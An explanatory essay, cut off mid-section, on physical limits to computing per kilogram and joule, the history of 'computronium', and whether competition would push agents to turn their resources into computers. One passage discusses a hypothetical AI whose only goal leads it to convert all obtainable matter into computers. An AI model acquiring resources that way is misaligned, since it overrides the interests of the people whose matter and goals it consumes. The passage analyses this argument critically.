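# Physical limits on computational density and whether competition would drive agents to maximise computation

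## What is computational density, and what is the claim about competing agents?

Computational density is how much computing a physical object does, or how much information it stores, per unit of mass, volume or surface area. Chip makers raise it by fitting more transistors onto each square millimetre of silicon. Physicists ask how high it could go under the laws of nature, whatever the technology. Some limit must exist, because every computation uses physical parts that obey physical law, as the IBM physicist Landauer (1991) pointed out.

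Several writers on the far future and artificial intelligence, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, have argued that agents competing for resources would end up turning most of what they hold into computers. An agent here is anything that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. The argument combines a claim about physics, concerning how much computing anyone can get out of a kilogram or a joule, with a claim about competition, concerning who ends up with those resources and what they do with them. Someone could accept either claim and doubt the other.

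### Bits, heat and entropy

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A light switch stores one bit, up or down. Ten switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and each further switch doubles the number. A logical operation takes bits as input and produces bits as output by a fixed rule. A microwave oven performs an AND operation, running only if the door is shut and someone has pressed start.

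An operation is irreversible if its input cannot always be worked out from its output. Bennett and Landauer (1985), in *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation*, give the example of addition, where a 4 might have come from 2 + 2, 1 + 3 or 0 + 4. AND is also irreversible. An oven applies AND if it runs only when the door is closed and someone has pressed start. If it is off, the door may be open, nobody may have pressed start, or both. When all four input combinations are equally likely, the two inputs carry 2 bits of information and the output carries about 0.81, so each AND discards about 1.19 bits on average. NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, discards nothing. Erasing a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, discards the whole bit.

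Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with what an observer can see. A pack of cards in factory order has one possible arrangement, while a well-shuffled pack could be in any of about 8 × 10⁶⁷, and specifying which one takes about 226 bits. Physicists count the arrangements of atoms in the same way and write entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One bit of entropy is therefore k ln 2, or roughly 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

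A body's temperature determines how much its entropy changes when it gains or loses heat. Heat flows from a hot spoon to cool soup, never the other way. A joule that leaves a spoon at 350 kelvin lowers the spoon's entropy by 1/350 of a joule per kelvin. The same joule raises the entropy of soup at 300 kelvin by 1/300 of a joule per kelvin, which is more, so the total entropy rises. A heat bath is a body of surroundings so large that taking in heat does not change its temperature. The sea is a heat bath, but the soup is not, because the spoon warms it.

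A computer releases heat when it discards information. Bennett and Landauer illustrate this with two rubber balls, one dropped from a height of one metre and the other from two. Without friction, each would keep bouncing to its original height, so an observer could always tell them apart. With friction, both come to rest on the floor, and the difference between them passes into the surroundings as heat. Similarly, a memory cell that has been reset to 0 no longer shows whether it held a 0 or a 1. The least heat released per erased bit is the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the heat bath that receives the heat.

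A computer that erases bits needs a heat bath with enough spare capacity to absorb the heat. *Crystalline Computation* (Margolus, 1998) describes a simulated crystal in which every site has a few spare bits that record heat. A site can drop to a lower energy only if its spare bits have room to record the energy released. A solid block of computing hardware has a related problem, because its middle is far from anything large enough to serve as a heat bath.

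### Four measures

People use "density" and "efficiency" loosely for at least four quantities.

| Measure | What it relates | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second per kilogram | speed to mass | a spacecraft, where every kilogram is expensive to launch |
| Operations per second per cubic metre | speed to volume | a machine whose parts must exchange signals quickly |
| Bits stored per kilogram | memory to mass | an archive that people seldom read |
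| Operations per joule | work done to energy used | a phone running on its battery |

Only the first three are densities. Operations per joule is an efficiency, and a machine of any size or weight can have a high one. Two identities connect the speed measures:

operations per second per kilogram = operations per joule × watts per kilogram

operations per second per cubic metre = operations per second per kilogram × kilograms per cubic metre

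The first identity explains most of the confusion. A designer can raise speed per kilogram by reducing the energy each operation uses or by putting more power through the same kilogram, but the second method doesn't improve efficiency.

Consider a single machine run at two speeds. Bennett and Landauer discuss an idealised mechanical computer whose moving parts meet only viscous friction, the kind that grows in proportion to speed. Halve the speed and each step costs half the energy. With invented but convenient numbers, suppose that such a machine weighs one kilogram and, at full speed, performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 1,000 watts. That is 10¹² operations per joule. Now run it at a tenth of the speed. Each operation costs a tenth as much energy and there are a tenth as many of them, so the power falls a hundredfold, to 10 watts. The slow machine manages 10¹³ operations per joule, ten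 times better than before, and 10¹⁴ operations per second per kilogram, ten times worse. Its memory per kilogram has not changed at all. (Real chips also leak current while they sit idle, so slowing them down stops paying at some point.)

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) relates a device's speed to its energy and its memory to its number of degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its parts can vary. There is no reason to expect the same arrangement of matter to maximise both speed and memory.

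The number of operations a computer performs per second also depends on what counts as one operation. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, reports the performance of a special-purpose computer designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change in step, each by the same rule, according to the states of nearby cells. The same prototype updated about 3 billion cells per second when each cell held one bit, and about 200 million when each held sixteen. The fifteenfold difference comes from how much work counts as one update. Comparisons between unlike machines can be distorted in the same way on a much larger scale.

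### From programmable matter to computronium

The word *computronium* originally had a more specific meaning than it does now, and its origins include a machine called CAM-8. Margolus worked from 1980 to 1995 in MIT's Information Mechanics Group with Edward Fredkin, Tommaso Toffoli and Charles Bennett, who was also Landauer's co-author. The group wanted to know how to match computing to the structure of microscopic physics. According to Chen (2021), writing for the American Physical Society, Margolus and Toffoli coined the phrase "programmable matter" for CAM-8 in 1991. It meant a substance made of tiny identical computing elements, each connected only to its neighbours, that could imitate other physical systems such as a flowing liquid. Toffoli (2021), in *Toffoli vita*, dates the machine's development to 1987–1993 and also describes it as an embodiment of programmable matter.

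The word "computronium" is at least slightly older than the usual account, which credits it to the same authors and year. Science News published a feature called *Computronium* on 17 February 1990, with the subtitle "The 'Element' That Imitates". The subtitle fits the early sense of the word, a material whose purpose was imitation.

In the 1993 paper, Margolus wrote that only machines that copy the spatial locality of the laws of physics can reach the "maximum computational density allowed by the laws of physics". Locality means that things act directly only on what is next to them. A computer built this way, with a small region of the machine standing for a small region of the problem, avoids sending data over long distances, but the programmer must recast every problem in that spatial form.

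CAM-8 used ordinary memory chips, and the prototype contained about as much technology as a cheap workstation of the time, yet it ran cellular automata as fast as supercomputers did. The US defence research agency DARPA then cancelled its parallel-processing projects before anyone had built a large version. Margolus adds in *Crystalline Computation* that the fluid simulations that had motivated the machine suited it less well than people had hoped. In the same chapter he extrapolated to the distant future, when he expected the most powerful general-purpose computers to be crystals of identical computing elements. He wrote that with elements of molecular size, a small chunk of "computeronium" (the chapter's spelling) would have more computing power than all the world's computers of 1998 combined. Nobody had made any, and the chapter doesn't explain how to.

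The meaning of "computronium" shifted as the word moved out of the laboratory. On 17 November 1998, a mailing-list reader liked the term as a name for "optimized computational matters". Leitl (1998) replied with the passage from Margolus, but the reader was already using the newer sense, in which the word means matter that computes as well as possible, with no reference to imitation. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined computronium as matter turned into an "optimized, maximally efficient computer", and in a mailing-list post of December 2001 changed this to a computer of the "maximum physically achievable efficiency". In both versions, Yudkowsky cautioned that what qualifies depends on the technology one assumes. On Yudkowsky's account, a computer made of sliding molecular rods would probably be too crude, because each element needs hundreds or thousands of atoms. A grid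 in which every atom does some computing comes closer.

The term "programmable matter", meanwhile, took on a different meaning. Chen says it is now used for materials that change their shape, elasticity or electrical properties when triggered, such as a sheet that folds itself into a small robot, carries loads and then dissolves in acetone.

Computronium now means matter arranged into the best computer that amount of matter can make. JoshuaFox (2012) gives a definition of this sort in *Computronium*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. Pablo, in *Computronium*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, refers to "physical resources" rather than matter, a term that also covers energy. Neither definition specifies what "best" means. For the machine run at two speeds, the fast setting is better if mass is scarce and the slow one is better if energy is scarce. So there may be no single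 substance that counts as computronium until someone specifies which of the four measures it should maximise.

### The claim about competition

The claim is that agents that compute more than their rivals gain a growing share of the available matter and energy, so if competition lasts long enough, most of it will end up in computers about as dense as physics and engineering allow.

"Therefore" could stand for several different mechanisms, and they need different evidence.

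On one reading, agents choose to compute more for an instrumental reason, which is that computing helps them reach almost any final goal. JoshuaFox's entry begins with a machine whose only goal is a mathematical calculation, which would convert all the mass it could get into computers. The entry then extends the conclusion to many other goals, on two conditions. Extra computing must make the agent better at reaching the goal, and building the computers must not use up matter, time or effort that the goal needs more. The second condition excludes many goals. For example, an agent that wants forests, or a great many living people, loses some of what it wants with every tonne it converts. This reading has little to do with competition, since it would apply just as well to a singleton, a single decision-making order able to prevent competition within its domain.

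Markets could produce a similar outcome even if nobody wanted computers for their own sake. A firm buys another machine as long as the machine earns more than it costs, and rivals that fail to do so lose customers. How far this goes depends on what the next unit of computing is worth. Computing could be very profitable at today's quantities and still settle at a small share of all resources if returns fall as the quantity grows or customers still want food, houses and travel. Markets also depend on property rights and laws, which can change.

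Selection is a change in a population because some variants persist, grow or copy themselves more than others, whatever anyone intends. If agents that devote more of their resources to computing spread faster, and their offshoots inherit this tendency, then agents that compute heavily will come to dominate even if every agent alive at the start would have preferred otherwise. On this reading of the claim, competition matters most and agents' preferences tell us least about the outcome, which depends on growth rates and inheritance. Selection could just as easily favour simple devices that copy themselves and barely compute, if those spread fastest.

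### More computing, or denser computing

The second sentence of the claim contains two predictions, and a formula helps to pull them apart. Let M be the mass an agent holds, f the fraction of it that the agent has made into computers, and d the computational density of those computers in operations per second per kilogram. The total rate of computing is

C = M × f × d

Competition could push C upwards without raising f or d, because an agent at a frontier, where matter is still unclaimed, can raise C by collecting more of it. The full claim requires f to approach 1 and d to approach the physical maximum, and each of these needs its own argument.

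A limited power supply can instead favour lower density. Suppose the owner of the one-kilogram machine has a fixed supply of 1,000 watts. One machine at full speed uses all of it and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hundred machines at a tenth of the speed use the same 1,000 watts and perform 10¹⁶ operations per second. The owner gets ten times the computing at a tenth of the density, but needs a hundred times the mass. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a kilogram relative to a watt, and on how urgent the task is, since each machine takes ten times as long over each step.

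An agent might want a denser computer because signals, which cannot travel faster than light, take less time to pass between its parts, or because the agent cannot get more matter and has to make better use of what it has. But Miller and Fredkin, in *Two-state, Reversible, Universal Cellular Automata in Three Dimensions*, hold that there is a strong argument against ever packing ordinary irreversible logic densely at the nanometre scale. Margolus identifies heat as the problem with three-dimensional machines of this kind. Doubling the width of a solid cube of this hardware multiplies the heat it produces by eight, but the surface through which it loses heat by only four. An agent that wanted only more computing could avoid this problem by building a second cube well away from the first, without increasing density.

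## What ceiling do quantum mechanics and gravity set?

Even an agent that could build anything the laws of physics allow and remove heat at any rate would face a maximum d, the number of operations per second per kilogram. This is because a system needs energy to change quickly, and a kilogram contains a fixed amount of energy. Storage per kilogram also has a maximum, and the argument for that limit involves gravity.

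### How fast anything can change

Two quantum states can differ so slightly that no measurement reliably tells them apart. Physicists call them orthogonal, or distinguishable, if some measurement always can. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system needs a minimum time to get from one state to another that is distinguishable from it:

t ≥ h / 4E

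Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy, counted from the lowest energy it can have.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. A quantum state is usually a blend of energy levels, and each level behaves like a clock hand that makes (energy ÷ h) turns per second. A state with half its weight on a level of energy zero and half on a level of energy 2E has an average energy of E. The first hand stands still while the second makes 2E/h turns per second. After half a turn, which takes h/4E, the hands point in opposite directions and cancel, and the state has become distinguishable from the one it started in.

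No other blend of energy levels reaches a distinguishable state sooner at the same average energy. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is a sum of cosines and a sum of sines, with one term of each per energy level, and both sums must equal zero when the two states are distinguishable. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for all x ≥ 0, to each level. Adding up the results gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which rearranges to the theorem, t ≥ h/4E.

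Physicists already had a similar bound that used the spread of the energy instead of its average. But a state with a modest average energy can have a very large spread, so the older bound did not limit the speed of a machine with a fixed energy supply. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that the two bounds taken together are tight.

The minimum time h/4E applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long series of new states needs at least twice as long for each step, h/2E. Each extra joule therefore adds at most about 6 × 10³³ flips per second, or 3 × 10³³ steps per second in a long series.

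### All the energy in a kilogram

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied the theorem to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its total energy is mc², or 8.99 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the most it can do is

4mc² / h = 4 × (8.99 × 10¹⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The machine's design does not affect the total speed. If a thousand gates share the energy equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed of a single gate that has all of it.

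In 1962, Hans Bremermann published a lower figure of mc²/h, or 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. It is four times smaller because Bremermann allowed a time of h/E for each bit, where the theorem requires only h/4E. A two-level system can flip four times as fast as Bremermann's figure allows, so the figure is not a stricter limit. Lloyd reports that critics thought its derivation misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, describes the derivation's validity as largely disputed.

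*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) raises a different objection, based on gravity. Bremermann's derivation needs a processor smaller than h/mc, which for a kilogram is about 2 × 10⁻⁴² metres, far smaller than the black hole that a kilogram would form. The paper instead proposes a maximum of about 10⁴³ bits per second, whatever the mass. That may well be right for changes that happen one after another, but it is less clear why it should limit a machine with many parts working at once. Lloyd's laptop reaches its total with about 10³¹ bits that each change about 10¹⁹ times a second.

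### How many bits fit

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a general limit on storage in 1981. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πER / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. The argument starts from black holes, whose entropy is proportional to their surface area. If an object could hold more entropy than the bound allows, someone could drop it into a black hole and the hole's surface would grow too little to make up for the entropy that had disappeared, so the total entropy of the universe would fall.

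A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres. For a kilogram inside it, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Adding mass raises the bound until the contents collapse into a black hole, which would happen at about seven times the mass of the Earth. The sphere would then hold about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits.

Black holes are the only known objects that reach Bekenstein's bound. Lloyd estimated how much information a kilogram in a litre could store by counting the arrangements available to known particles, treating the whole kilogram as radiation filling the litre. Radiation with that much energy has a temperature of 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin and an entropy of 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by k ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's figure. Including ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise the answer only tenfold.

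In the laptop with the most memory, all the matter has turned into energy, leaving no solid parts. Lloyd likens it to a thermonuclear explosion or a small piece of the Big Bang. To an outsider it would look like a hot, disordered plasma, but to work as a computer it would have to be in one exactly known state at every moment. Frank (2002), in *The Physical Limits of Computing*, doubts that anyone could store data stably this way. Controlling such a field seems to need a solid structure around it, and light at this density would press on that structure with roughly 10¹⁶ pounds per square inch. The laptop would also have to shed the heat from correcting its errors, which Lloyd puts at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun.

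### A black hole as a computer

Compressing a one-kilogram computer shortens the time signals take to cross it. The extreme case is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. Its energy would be unchanged, so by the Margolus–Levitin theorem it could still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but it could store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly the number Bekenstein's formula gives for a kilogram at that radius. A signal would take about as long to travel round the hole as a bit takes to flip, so the computer would work serially. In a one-litre computer of the same mass, each bit flips about ten billion times before a signal gets across.

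Using a black hole as a computer would mean encoding the problem in the matter that forms it and reading the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. This works only if black holes process the information that falls in rather than destroy it. Lloyd took string theory as evidence that they do, but left the question to a future theory of quantum gravity.

A one-kilogram black hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform at most about 10³² operations in that time. An ordinary solid of the same mass, running at the ceiling derived below, would perform that many in two nanoseconds.

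People sometimes mix up the two memory figures. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives the ultimate laptop a memory of 10¹⁷ bits per kilogram, which is close to the black-hole figure and fourteen orders of magnitude below the figure for the litre of radiation.

### An ordinary solid

Almost all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its atomic nuclei and takes no part in computation. Frank points out that presumably only the energy actively involved in the computation counts towards the speed limit. In a solid, that energy can't be much more than one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per atom, because the bonds that hold the solid together have energies of only a few electronvolts each.

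A kilogram of carbon contains 5.0 × 10²⁵ atoms. At one electronvolt each they hold 8 million joules, and

4E / h = 4 × (8.0 × 10⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second,

ten orders of magnitude below the laptop. Even this is generous, since 8 million joules is about twice the energy that a kilogram of TNT releases. The machine would hold that energy in its working parts and reuse it, and the theorem does not require it to burn any.

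Memory capacity falls by much less. One bit per atom gives 5 × 10²⁵ bits, and an atom might hold a few more in its nuclear spin, its electrons and the choice of isotope. Frank would be surprised if stable storage exceeded about 10 bits per cubic ångström (roughly the space a hydrogen atom takes up) by 2102. Lloyd expected engineers to get closer to the limit on memory than on speed, though at 10¹² bits per second, reading even 10²³ bits once would take thousands of years.

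| One kilogram as | Operations per second | Bits stored | Changes per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation filling a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |
| Solid carbon, with one electronvolt and one bit per atom | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

### Does energy limit speed at all?

Every speed in the table depends on the assumption that each operation takes the computer to a state distinguishable from the previous one. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a system for which this assumption is false.

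The design develops an idea of Richard Feynman's. A computation's G gates are arranged in a row, and a clock register records how many have acted. With the right interactions between the parts, the clock reading behaves like a particle moving along a line, and when the particle is at position x, the first x gates have acted. If the particle had a sharp position, every step would lead to a new distinguishable state and take at least h/4E. Jordan spreads the particle into a wave about as long as the row of gates. Long runs of idle steps come before and after the real ones, so the wave starts where no gate has acted and ends where all of them have.

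The computer passes through only about three distinguishable states on the way to the finished computation, however many gates (G) it applies. The exact time at which each gate acts is uncertain, but the timings are all correlated, so the gates still act in the right order. In Jordan's example, with 2G idle steps at each end, a measurement at the end finds the computation finished at least 88 per cent of the time.

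This leaves the theorem intact but shows that it does not imply a limit on computing. The number of gates per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to G, without limit. *Quantum speed limits* accepts that energy alone does not determine a computer's maximum speed.

Still, Jordan's construction doesn't show how to build a very fast computer. The ratio grows because the energy shrinks. If the interactions between its parts have a fixed strength, the basic version gets slower as G increases, and an improved version keeps a constant speed. To keep getting faster at a fixed energy, the improved version would need interactions that strengthen in proportion to G, and the basic version would need them to strengthen in proportion to G². Jordan leaves open whether any design can avoid this requirement and whether such a machine could cope with noise.

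The construction lowers computational density, at least in its simple form. Its clock needs one extra qubit (a quantum bit) for every gate, so a longer computation needs a heavier machine that runs no faster, and the operations per second per kilogram go down. Jordan also gives a more compact clock, but it needs more qubits to interact at once.

Jordan suggests deriving a speed limit instead from the maximum speed of signals and the maximum packing density of qubits. A gate that acts on two neighbouring qubits can't finish before a signal has crossed the gap between them. In diamond, neighbouring atoms are 0.154 nanometres apart, which light crosses in about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. If every gate uses two atoms, a kilogram of diamond could perform at most about 5 × 10⁴³ operations per second. Rejecting the energy argument altogether therefore raises the ceiling for solid carbon about a thousandfold,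 but the ceiling is still ten million times below 5.4 × 10⁵⁰.

### From ceilings to machines

Some real gates already run about as fast as the theorem allows for the energy that drives them. Lloyd made this point about early quantum computers that stored bits in nuclear spins. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) describes a way to estimate a gate's energy from its shortest running time, without any knowledge of the hardware. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as typical drive energies in superconducting machines, which suggests that those gates also run near the limit.

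Going further requires more energy per gate, and ordinary hardware gains relatively little speed from it. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (Woods, 2024) proved that a computer with classical control can speed up only as the square root of the power it receives, while one with suitable quantum control could speed up almost in proportion. The result is theoretical, and Woods did not build such a machine. *A Square-Root Barrier to Quantum Gate Speed under Linear Coupling* (Restrepo Gaviria and Woods, 2026) then showed that even exotic quantum pulses face the square-root limit if they act on the qubit through the usual linear coupling, so four times the pulse energy gives at most about twice the speed. In the paper's simulations, "squeezed" pulses changed the speed by less than 0.9 per cent.

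For a claim about what competing agents would build, 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram is a much better ceiling than 5.4 × 10⁵⁰, because the larger number requires exact control of a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and no one has proposed a way to do that. The smaller number is still not a forecast, because it leaves out the energy needed to erase information. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit implies that a single kilogram would need at least 1.4 × 10²⁰ watts, about 800 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

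## What is the least energy a computation must use?

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, the Landauer limit, follows from the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall on average. A box containing one gas molecule can illustrate why.

### One molecule in a box

Suppose the box touches a heat bath at temperature T and a partition divides it into equal halves. The bit is 0 when the molecule is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. To erase the bit, an operator must use a procedure that leaves the molecule on the left whichever side it started on. Checking the molecule's position first would only copy the bit into the operator's memory, which would then need erasing.

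The operator can pull out the partition, let the molecule wander through the whole volume V, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until only the left half remains. A single molecule presses on the piston with an average pressure of kT divided by the volume, as in the ordinary gas law. The work is therefore

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from v = V/2 to v = V, which equals kT ln 2.

The bath holds the temperature steady, so the molecule's average energy does not change and all of this work passes into the bath as heat.

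Could a cleverer procedure do it for less? In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that runs on the same box. The operator inserts the partition, records in a memory bit which half holds the molecule, and lets the molecule push a piston through the empty half. The expansion draws kT ln 2 of heat from the bath and turns it into work. The box is then back where it began, and only the memory bit has changed. If the operator could reset that bit for less than kT ln 2, the whole cycle would turn heat from a single bath into work, over and over, and break the second law. (The argument assumes that recording the molecule's position need cost nothing.)

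*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a shorter derivation. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, which falls to zero when the bit is reset to 0. The surrounding heat bath has to gain at least that much entropy, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is

(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

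so one watt pays for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. An AND operation, which discards 1.19 bits on average, needs at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) point out in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the limit applies only to a machine that keeps reusing its memory. A machine supplied with blank memory from outside can record data with almost no heat until the blanks run out, but blank memory is itself a resource that someone had to prepare.

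### Why a refrigerator does not help

Cooling a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum total energy needed to run it. The limit is proportional to temperature, so at 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, erasing a bit can release as little as 3.8 × 10⁻²³ joules. But if the surroundings are at 300 kelvin, a refrigerator has to use energy to pump that heat out to them.

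Write T_c for the temperature of the computer and T_h for that of the surroundings. Erasing a bit puts at least Q = kT_c ln 2 of heat into the cold space. An ideal refrigerator, one that reaches the efficiency limit found by Sadi Carnot, needs work of Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c to move this heat to the surroundings. The total is

Q + Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c = Q × T_h/T_c = kT_h ln 2,

and the temperature of the computer has dropped out. In the helium example the refrigerator uses 74 joules for every joule it removes, which brings the total back to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Real refrigerators do worse.

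The same cancellation applies to any energy use that is a fixed multiple of kT. Cooling saves energy overall only if it reduces some other loss, such as that from electrical resistance or leakage current, by more than the refrigerator uses. The temperature that matters for erasure is that of the place where the heat finally ends up, which is why some writers have considered computing in the far future, when the surroundings will be colder.

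### Measuring the heat from one bit

Landauer proposed the limit in 1961, but nobody could test it for half a century. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) reported the first test. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two nearby points 10,000 times a second, creating two wells with a barrier between them, and which well held the bead determined the bit's value.

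To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT over one second. It then pushed the bead towards the chosen well by moving the water past it with steadily increasing force for up to about 40 seconds, and raised the barrier again. The team typically averaged its results over more than 600 cycles, and at best the bead ended in the chosen well about 95 per cent of the time.

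A thermometer can't measure heat as small as 10⁻²¹ joules, so the team calculated it from the force on the bead and the path it took. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) also used the particle's path. In the 2012 experiment, the average heat fell towards the Landauer limit as the cycles got longer but never went below it. Some single runs did go below it, and in some of these the bead took heat from the water. In the fuller 2015 account, a curve fitted to the best runs levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with a predicted 0.693 kT, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT on each measurement.

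These figures cover only the bead. The laser beam carried at least 15 milliwatts, or 0.6 joules over a 40-second push, about 2 × 10²⁰ times the heat the team was trying to detect. The experiment supports the limit for the memory, but provides very little evidence about the minimum energy a whole computer would need.

Later tests were faster and came closer to the limit. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, replaced the bead with a tiny vibrating lever in air. They reached the limit in 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 seconds in earlier work, with an uncertainty of 1 per cent.

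Some experiments have erased a bit using less than kT ln 2. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes a bead memory with two unequal wells, in which some erasures took less work than the limit. A particle that moves from a narrow well to a wide one gains entropy, so the surroundings have to gain less. The saving disappears once the particle has to go back. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) reports erasing a bit for over 20 per cent less than the limit. A feedback loop tracked the lever that stored the bit, and switched between wells at a different point depending on which well the lever was leaving. The paper compares the loop to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so appears to get work without doing any. The loop is part of the machine, so a full account would have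 to include the energy needed to run it.

The evidence is less direct in quantum systems. The 2025 review covers tests with a trapped ion and with nuclear spins. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) used two ultracold clouds of rubidium atoms, linked so that atoms could pass between them. They cut the link within about two milliseconds and tracked the clouds for up to 65 milliseconds. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, then compared the system's entropy change with the energy that went into the environment. The results matched theory, but the experiment tested a generalised form of Landauer's relation and did not involve erasing a bit.

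### The price of speed

Every experiment that reached the limit did so slowly. For the bead, the 2015 account fits the average heat to

heat = kT (ln 2 + B/τ),

where τ is the time spent pushing and B is about 8 seconds. A 40-second push therefore costs about 0.9 kT, and a 5-second push about 2.3 kT. The extra heat comes from friction, because the bead has to cross the same stretch of water in less time.

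Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, calculated the least work for very fast erasure of this kind. If the operator can only tilt the wells and change the height of the barrier, the work for nearly certain success approaches

W ≈ m/(μτ),

where m is the average squared distance of the particle from the barrier and μ is its mobility, the speed it picks up per unit of force. An operator who could shape the wells at will would need half as much. The tilt drags the particle along even when it is already on the correct side, while a perfectly shaped force would leave it alone.

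Under this formula, placing the wells ten times closer together makes m a hundred times smaller. If mobility is unchanged, the denser memory uses much less energy at the same speed, or runs a hundred times faster for the same energy.

A lever in air, unlike a bead in water, has so little friction that it sheds heat slowly. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, found that fast erasure takes extra work mainly because it heats the memory itself. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, explored this further with a lever that vibrates about 1,090 times a second. They trained a neural network on a simulation, using a method modelled on evolution, to find the way of moving the wells that takes the least work, and then ran its solutions on the real lever.

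For slow erasures, the work needed followed the same 1/τ rule as for the bead. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, about nine milliseconds, took roughly 1.1 kT. The rule broke down when the erasure was shorter than the lever's settling time of about two vibrations. The lever could not pass its heat to the air in time, so squeezing it into one well doubled its temperature. This heating alone raises the average work from kT ln 2 to kT, an increase of about 44 per cent, before any friction.

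The network's solutions still did far better than the simple procedure. They needed a quarter of the work for an erasure lasting one vibration. At speeds where the simple procedure failed completely, they left the lever in the wrong well in 0.1% to 1% of attempts, which is still far too often for a computer.

### The price of reliability

A memory has to keep its bit despite the random thermal motion around it. With a barrier of 8 kT, the bead would jump to the other well by itself about once every 3,000 seconds, and at 2.2 kT about once every ten seconds. In simulations, the erasure succeeded about 94 per cent of the time with a barrier of 8 kT and about 99 per cent with 15 kT.

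The chance of a kick larger than E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), so reliability is cheap to improve but never free. Suppose a machine erases 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second for a year, or about 10²⁸ in all, and its owner wants to expect no more than one error. Each bit then needs a barrier of about

kT ln 10²⁸ ≈ 65 kT.

If the machine dissipates that energy every time it changes a bit, as ordinary logic does, each erasure uses over 90 times the Landauer limit. A designer could lower the energy by tolerating more errors and correcting them, but correction also erases bits.

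The second law does not require the 65 kT to be wasted. In the bead experiment, raising and lowering the barrier slowly should release no heat on average, because the heat released in one direction is absorbed in the other. The principle's best-known critic and its defenders disagree mainly about whether a molecular-scale machine could recover the energy that protects its bits.

### Norton's objections

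John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for more than two decades that the standard proofs of Landauer's principle are unsound. In *Eaters of the lotus* (2005), he accepted that the principle holds for procedures like the one with the piston. In his view, the entropy comes from pulling out the partition and letting the molecule spread, and nobody had shown that every erasure needs such a step.

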